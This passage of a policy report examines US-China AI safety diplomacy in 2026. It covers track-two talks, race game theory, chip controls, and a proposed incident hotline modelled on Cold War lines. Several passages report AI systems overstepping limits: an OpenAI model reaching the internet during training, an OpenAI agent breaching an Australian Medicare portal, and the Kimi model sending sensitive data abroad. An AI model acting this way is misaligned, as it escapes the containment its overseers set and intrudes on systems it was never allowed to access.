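The London statement is the latest. Its signatories warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. They urged countries to defend against this threat together.

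### Companies in Geneva, and the meetings of 2026

In early 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian company, had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state institutions. *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, in Asia Business Daily, says that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation better known for its work on Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the meetings. It adds that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so only the North American side included company staff. The participants discussed risks and investment in safety research, but there is no public text from which to judge the results.

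Companies from both countries have worked together on narrower technical matters. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes how a coalition that included Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu, as well as Microsoft, Google and Meta, wrote security standards for language models through a Geneva-based body.

Other unofficial talks in 2026 covered AI. In August, about 40 people attended a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing hosted by the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026). Chinese officials took part, and the agenda included AI, trade and political trust. Samm Sacks told NPR that she had joined several substantive discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer, and that people spoke more candidly because they didn't have to reach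 a public consensus. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said such talks can gain time and prepare the ground for official ones, but need some support from both governments to work.

### Did the talks shape official texts?

The strongest claim of influence concerns the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, was more careful, saying at the Brookings webinar that the two teams had found they agreed on the principle and that the presidents had later endorsed it.

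In January 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended human control over nuclear decisions as an early goal for official talks. Ryan Hass, one of its two authors, takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. In May, American officials publicly asked China to declare that AI would never control its nuclear weapons, Asia Financial reported. That month in Geneva, officials from both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer, according to The Japan Times (2024). Six months later, the presidents' Lima statement included human control over nuclear decisions.

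The order of events fits Shanahan's account, but the American government had the idea before the paper appeared. Before the November 2023 summit, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy then and joined the dialogue later, so he may well have brought the idea from the government to the scholars.

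Unofficial talks could have mattered more in Beijing, which had not made the same promise to Washington. Years of discussion may have helped Chinese experts reassure their government that the promise was safe to accept. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from participants. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar who has taken part in unofficial AI talks, discusses the Lima consensus in the report by Xiao and colleagues without crediting those talks. He describes them as a supplementary channel that can eventually support official ones. The White House presented the leaders' points on AI in Lima as building on their governments' dialogue and UN resolutions. The unofficial talks probably helped, but Shanahan's "only" is too strong.

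Other claims have less support. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the 2023 summit without unofficial dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. That may be right, but no document or named witness supports it.

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, proposed stronger communication channels for major AI incidents. American officials proposed an alert system in September, but nobody has shown that they took the idea from her. In 2024, the Brookings roadmap had already recommended sharing information about incidents.

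The London statement also warned about hacking by private groups. In May 2026 Bessent said that talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The statement need not have influenced him, because Claude Mythos Preview had by then alarmed both governments and scientists, which is enough to explain why both raised the subject.

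### Who can speak, and who is missing

Critics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely, since many work for state universities or institutes and could risk their careers by contradicting the government. One American participant told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was probably there to collect intelligence. He did not mind, because he wanted his arguments to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get them there faster. His reasoning does less to address the doubt about whether Chinese participants can speak freely.

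Chinese participants seem to disagree openly about technology. At the Brookings webinar, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Xiao said that other Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. Military policy was harder to discuss. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the dialogue was still waiting for similar public documents from China. A public webinar is weak evidence of what participants say in private, but they can hardly explain a policy that their government won't discuss.

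Many of the same people attend these talks. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao among the signatories of the first three IDAIS statements, and all four founders were at the London meeting. Tsinghua scholars took part in IDAIS, the Brookings dialogue and the company meetings in Geneva. Organisers see an advantage in this. Meserole said that dinners and side conversations had built enough trust for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue to continue online during the pandemic. Xiao said that more than 20 other Chinese experts contribute without attending every round. But people who have known one another for years may find it easier to agree among themselves than to persuade colleagues at home who distrust the talks. Recruiting new people is also difficult. In May 2026, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported a complaint that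 senior Western figures had become harder to bring into direct talks with China.

Most of the bilateral talks rarely include experts from third countries. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has an American team and a Chinese team, and other countries mainly provide the venue. The only speaker from another country at its 2025 webinar was Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came out of a meeting in Beijing that also discussed semiconductors, lists delegation members from only the two countries.

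IDAIS is more open. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, both work in Canada, and a Canadian company, Cohere, took part in the company meetings. But none of the IDAIS founders works in South or Southeast Asia, and China is the only Asian country where the series has met. Singapore has gathered a wider group by hosting its own conference. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to its 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes loss of control and secure testing. But it is a research agenda, so it doesn't give Singapore a place in bilateral talks about military AI.

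Meserole defended starting with two countries by arguing that useful norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread. He hoped that AI would follow the same path. Sun suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle next, and denies that the aim is a "G2" in which two powers decide for everybody. This would bring in more nuclear powers, but most countries would still only be commenting on a text that others had written. At a UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, Edelman heard poorer countries complain that they were given the rules of AI without helping to make them.

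## How does the race between them limit what talks can do?

Both governments worry about dangerous AI, and both want their own companies to lead. An official in either capital who proposes slower development or stricter testing has to explain what happens if the other country agrees and then carries on as before. Each government's answer depends on how much it fears an accident compared with losing the race, and on how much of the other's work it can see.

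### When restraint makes sense

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to describe the problem. Suppose each country can either race or restrain itself, for instance by finishing safety tests before it trains a stronger model. The payoffs below are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each cell. If either country races, it risks an accident that would hurt both, so the payoffs in those cells already include a 1-point deduction for each country.

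| Low accident cost (1) | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a higher score means a better outcome for a country. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise of restraint is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it, even if it were certain the other would keep its word.

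Now suppose both governments come to think an accident would be much worse, and the shared loss rises from 1 to 3. Each country then loses 2 more points in every cell where at least one of them races.

| High accident cost (3) | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the United States is sure China will hold back, it now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If it expects China to race, it should still race, because the accident risk exists anyway and holding back would also mean losing. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. The two stable outcomes are that both countries hold back or both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence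 is a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) ranks the payoffs in the same order.

With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a government thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the other will also hold back. Verification can lower that threshold. If inspectors would catch cheating early, the country that held back could catch up sooner, and its loss might be 1.5 instead of 2. The threshold would then fall to about 33 percent. Greater fear of an accident also lowers it. With a shared harm of 5, the threshold is 25 percent even without inspectors.

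Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model of two countries competing to develop superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of a system far beyond human abilities. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system. The model measures the cost of losing control, C, against the value of winning safely, which is 1. A country prefers to pause, provided its rival does too, once C reaches

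W × (1 − e^−B) × q ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

Here W is the advantage of winning (1 if the winner takes everything), s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and B is the boost from racing. For two equal countries with B at 1.5, the threshold is about 1.6. By a similar formula, a country would pause while its rival raced only if C were above about 8.9. Between those two values the countries are in a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on what each believes about the other.

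By the same formula, a larger American lead would make the United States more willing to pause but China less willing. If the leader would win four times out of five, its threshold falls almost to zero, while the follower's rises to about 3.1. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's evidence that fear of losing control is growing comes mainly from American polls and Western institutions, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Beijing.

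Other analysts also find that the game can change. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes into account states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds shared risks such as misuse to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

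Talks can give each government evidence about the risk from accidents. The race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, only if both believe that risk is high. If Washington thinks it is high and Beijing thinks it is low, China will race and the United States will race in reply. Talks can also set up ways for each side to check what the other is doing. Chips and data centres are easier to count than models, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting chips would then reveal less.

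Neither table includes payoffs for other countries. An accident could also hurt South Korea or Indonesia, but Washington and Beijing have little reason to consider that harm when they decide whether to race.

### Chips, rare earths and cyberattacks

In January 2026 the United States loosened its control on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster, as The Information's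 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported.

Few chips reached China, partly because China restricted them too. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August, Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Meanwhile, Chinese chips were taking over the market.

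On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind".

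The new restrictions of 16 November dealt with chips that never enter China. Controls on shipping chips to China do not stop a Chinese company from renting time on American chips in a Malaysian data centre and training a model from its offices in Shenzhen. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China and Russia to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

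The 132-page US rule on AI chip sales abroad took effect at once, without the usual public comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences. Checks on who uses a data centre could one day help verify an agreement, because they record who is computing where, but at present they serve US controls against China.

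The Treasury leads the AI dialogue with China, and BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Having one department in charge of both the talks and the rule may help Washington keep its policies consistent. It also means Chinese negotiators who come to discuss safety will face the department that wrote the latest restrictions.

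Beijing objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted but asked to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs to test the détente.

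China's best-known way to retaliate is to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, weapons and the machines that make chips. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much wider rules, which covered even some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths and made advanced chips and military AI subject to case-by-case review. Three weeks later it agreed to suspend the October rules for a year as part of the trade truce. Because each country can hurt the other's industry, both have a reason to keep the truce, but either could also draw safety talks into a dispute over minerals.

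Beijing may add AI itself to its export controls. China Briefing reported in November, before the Shenzhen summit, that China was proposing curbs on exports of AI technology. The summit brought no change in tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

The two governments also disagree about whether Chinese models are safe. Bessent said on 20 November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. A month earlier, Washington had ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry opposed that order and said that China gave equal weight to development and security and kept its AI "safe, controllable, and reliable".

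This general assurance does not address the charge about cyberattacks. The reported break-ins at South Korean banks using a DeepSeek model and the tests in which Chinese models' safeguards failed give the charge some support. But American models can cause trouble too. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's own technical report on a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To be protected from AI-driven attacks, a country would need both powers to take responsibility for their companies' models.

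### The American lead and Chinese fears of containment

Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a serious argument for this in 2024. He argued that a country well ahead of its rival can give up part of its lead to work on safety, and can bargain over international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. China might not wait quietly while the United States built a decisive advantage, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

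Events in 2026 partly support Bessent. Anthropic's lead with Claude Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a few months' head start, but the American lead did not protect the South Korean banks.

Chinese officials describe American controls as an attempt to hold back their country's technology, and the November rule supports this. In a passage quoted by Johnson, the rule states that its restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Washington gives national security as the reason, but the restrictions are meant to slow Chinese AI. The H200 licences complicate the charge of containment, since Washington was willing to sell China a good chip and Beijing limited how many came in.

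There is also a deeper suspicion in China that American safety proposals are a means of control. Some Chinese observers fear that sharing safety data is a trick to get their country's secrets, according to the article *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, explains there that Chinese strategists are wary of agreements with a more advanced rival, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. A deal that froze both countries' AI at its current level would keep China in second place, so Beijing has reason to refuse one even if it fears accidents.

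China may not be racing towards superintelligence in the way many Americans assume. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it, and they suggest that American talk of a race, much of it from technology companies, could provoke one. They also take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. They may be right about China's aims, but Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Trump does think there is a race. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

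### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research behind their successors. If such tools let one country see how fast another was moving, they could provide some of the confidence that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

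Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

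If Chinese models are about six months behind, that waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of the American lead, unless Chinese companies waited too. Those figures are a maximum, since other work could continue during the wait. But a second wait soon after the first could use up most of what was left. The United States can therefore manage a modest delay alone, but it would need some understanding with Beijing to delay repeatedly.

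David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that powerful companies shape rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than a small competitor. However, the waiting period would mainly delay companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The employees' letter is also harder to dismiss as a company's bid for advantage, although many of its signatories probably own shares in their employers.

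Verification is a harder problem. American evaluators could check compliance inside American companies, but China would have to let someone in to check Chinese ones. A waiting period would be especially hard to monitor, because an outsider would need to know when a company had begun using a new model for research. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring that limits on superintelligence would require. By early December the proposals had not become American law, and neither government had announced that they were part of the dialogue.

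### Is China playing for time?

Critics of dialogue suspect that Beijing wants the meetings more than their results. China is behind in AI, so it gains whenever the United States slows its companies or holds back new controls to keep the talks cordial. It can ask for better chips in exchange for progress on safety, and walk out over unrelated disputes. American diplomats complain that China has long used dialogue this way, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, and point to the climate talks it broke off in 2022.

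The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, offers some evidence for this suspicion. Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. If he was right, concern for the relationship gave Chinese users of those chips more time. But that concern covered the whole relationship, including the trade truce, and there is no sign that the AI talks caused the delay.

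US chip policy does not fit the theory that China has used the AI talks to win concessions. The United States relaxed its rule on H200s in January, months before the two governments resumed talks on AI, and tightened its controls after the New York talks in September. Beijing also accepted few of the H200s available to it, though it may have been holding out for something better. China complained about the November rule but still went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting. The separate round of AI talks promised for November apparently did not take place, and nobody has said which government was responsible.

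The better argument for dialogue is that some exchanges are worth having even if Washington doesn't trust China. If a Chinese company lost control of a model that was spreading through computers in several countries, Beijing would gain by warning Washington, because American companies could help stop it before it did more damage in China. That would be true even if Washington were hiding problems of its own. Unlike restraint in either of the two games, a warning benefits the sender whatever the other country does about its own development.

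The Cold War offers a precedent for cooperation between rivals. As Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent an accidental nuclear war because both wanted to avoid one. Rendall and colleagues likewise think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Deciding what the United States and China could safely share is a separate and more technical problem.

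A warning can reveal how capable a model is or how weak a company's security was, so a government may prefer to keep quiet. The government receiving it also has to believe it enough to act, and might suspect a trick to make it shut down its own systems. Exchanging warnings would also not slow the race. But if China is only playing for time, the United States loses little by exchanging them, provided that Washington does not postpone other measures to keep the talks going. It did not do so in November. Nobody has publicly reported a warning sent through the incident channel, so the case for these exchanges still rests on reasoning and Cold War experience.

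## Could they cooperate on the safety of the most advanced models?

Rivals can share safety work if both gain more from it than they lose by revealing secrets. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The devices made an accident less likely, and American officials could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this case and examines which kinds of AI safety research would be similarly safe to share.

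The paper considers four dangers. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the weaker side catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers want to protect from AI-driven attacks. A rival could also use the work to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides rely on. The paper concludes that shared protocols and research on verification carry less risk than shared infrastructure or evaluation methods. All 22 authors work at Western institutions, so their judgment is a better guide to what Washington could safely share than to what Beijing would accept.

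Incident warnings are the easiest form of cooperation to agree on, and limits on training or release are the hardest. So far, the two governments have agreed only on warnings.

### The incident channel, step by step

A warning about a serious incident lets the other country protect its own computers and makes it less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But it also reveals a failure to a rival. Bessent thinks Beijing has come to see the need for warnings because it had underestimated its own open models. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent told Mike Allen on *The Axios Show* that one cause of this change was an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

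The public agreement is very short. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers the channel in one sentence. A week later, Bessent was still describing a notification process as something he planned to propose, which suggests that the presidents had approved the idea but left its design for later.

A working channel needs at least six steps.

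| Step | What the two governments have said publicly |
|---|---|
| A developer detects an event | Nothing on what developers must watch for |
| The developer tells its government | Nothing on a duty to report or a deadline |
| The government judges the event against a threshold | Only that incidents should be "serious"; the American proposal spoke of threats to national security |
| A message goes out | It should go directly and promptly; nothing on who sends it or what it must contain |
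| Someone receives it | No office, staff or hours |
| The receiver acts | No duty to reply, help or warn anyone else |

The threshold is the hardest part to design. If it is too low, officials will send routine reports that reveal company secrets and lead the other side to ignore the channel, but if it is too high, nobody will use the channel until it is too late. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could suitably work together on a common definition of an AI incident. That definition would have to specify how large an incident must be and who should receive which information.

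Officials would do best to choose criteria they can check within hours. They could ask whether the model is still running outside its developer's control, whether it has entered somebody else's computers, and whether those computers run something essential, such as a hospital or a power grid. A threshold based on "national security" would leave more room for argument when officials have the least time for it.

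### Would OpenAI's September incident have triggered a warning?

On 20 September 2026, the day Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

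If the incident channel had already been open, the first step would have worked, because OpenAI noticed the event and stopped the run. It did so even though its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

The second step would have depended largely on the company. Bessent said in the Axios interview that the government's reviews of models were voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to the state's emergency office. It defines those incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or a sharply higher risk of catastrophe. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour.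 If a model escapes from a training run without damaging a network, the company may not have to report it under either set of rules.

If the report had reached Washington, an official would have had to decide whether the event threatened national security. The model had contacted an outside service, but the company had stopped the run and nobody had reported any harm, so the official would probably have said no. Warning Beijing would also have meant admitting, on the day of a negotiation, that a leading American company had failed to contain its own model.

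Even if Washington had sent a message, China would have had little to do except ask its own developers to check for a similar gap. That check would have been useful, but it could have waited for an ordinary technical exchange. A message through the channel also would not have reached any third country. Other governments could learn of the event within a week only because OpenAI published a report about it.

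Australia had a worse experience with an earlier incident. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. It wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

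Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, about 14 weeks after it happened. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and the way it gave notice was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government said the agent had obtained no personal information.

A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Most of the delay was at OpenAI, which took 83 days to send its email, and much of the rest was within the Australian government. Australia needed a staffed contact point and a rule requiring the company to report quickly. The United States and China need both for their own channel. If they required their companies to report promptly to that channel, they could easily require them to notify any other country whose systems a model had entered, though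 neither government has proposed this.

### Why earlier hotlines worked or failed

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The line between Washington and Moscow was in fact a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose text so that translators could work carefully and leaders would not have to respond on the spot. Crews staffed both ends around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour.

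The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. The Soviet navy was nearby and could have misread the flight. Like an AI incident warning, Johnson's message was intended to explain a sudden event before the other side had to guess what it meant.

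In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, including any accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on a missile-warning system if they created a risk of nuclear war. Officers therefore did not have to decide during an emergency whether to tell the other side. The United States and China have no such list for AI.

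The American and Chinese militaries have had less success. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American officials could not get their calls answered for hours. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

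The equipment worked in 2023, but China treated the call as something the United States had to earn by behaving well, while the United States thought a crisis was the time to talk. Some Chinese strategists also argue that reliable crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast. Chinese officers can also say little until the party leadership has settled its position, which takes time.

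An AI line would have some advantages over the military ones. A warning about a runaway model need not involve a dispute over territory, and Beijing could accept it without approving of anything the United States had done. However, an escaped model that attacked Chinese computers might look like an American cyberattack, and Beijing could again refuse to talk until its leaders had decided how to respond. The two governments could reduce that danger by promising to answer every message within a fixed time, even during a political quarrel, and by testing the line often enough to make its use routine. The September summit also produced a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so both sides seem to recognise that the existing lines are not good enough.

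The person who answers also has to understand the message. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know most about frontier models but only governments can manage a national crisis. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building a fuller system later. This is a scholar's suggestion and Beijing has not offered it, but it would take few resources and would fill the emptiest row in the table. On the American side, a Treasury official on night duty would need a direct line to someone who could judge whether a model was really out of control.

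### Testing practice

After warnings, testing practices are the easiest thing for the two countries to share. These cover which dangers to test a model for before its release, how to contain it during testing and who can stop the work. Better practices in one country reduce the risk that an accident there will spread to the other.

A rival would learn little from most of this, because companies already publish much of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared eight days after the September event, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company decided in October to cut its frontier models off from the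 internet during training. A Chinese laboratory could copy that rule without learning anything about how to build a stronger model.

Bessent said in November that he expected such an exchange, which comes close to a US offer. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing, according to EconoTimes, though Xiao would like a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Chinese companies could build on voluntary safety commitments that, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a think tank under China's industry ministry published in 2024. The first group of signatories had 17 companies.

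*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two sides should exchange safety methods without negotiating over them. Each would explain its precautions, and neither would make its own conditional on the other's. This keeps safety from becoming a bargaining chip in the trade talks. But neither side promises anything, so the exchange would help only developers that already want to be careful and don't know how.

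The choice of delegates matters too. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting on the US sending technical experts while China sent political officials. That is probably too simple, because the Chinese team also included people from the science and industry ministries. Still, a meeting about containment methods needs engineers on both sides.

Shared standards carry some risk that one side will write them to suit its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that China has done this with international telecommunications standards, though they consider such abuse the exception.

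### Evaluation methods

An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how far it gets through a simulated attack on a company's network. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods, each government could trust the other's results more easily, and the two governments would have a basis for the incident threshold.

The most useful evaluations are also the most sensitive. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can make the model better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their systems. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress. Hacking tests can reveal which parts of its country's infrastructure a government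 worries about.

Rivals can avoid much of this by sharing the less sensitive parts. They could study together why test scores are unreliable, for example because a model saw the questions during training. They could also use common testing software. Britain and Singapore have each built such tools, and an international network of AI safety institutes that does not include China used both in a trial.

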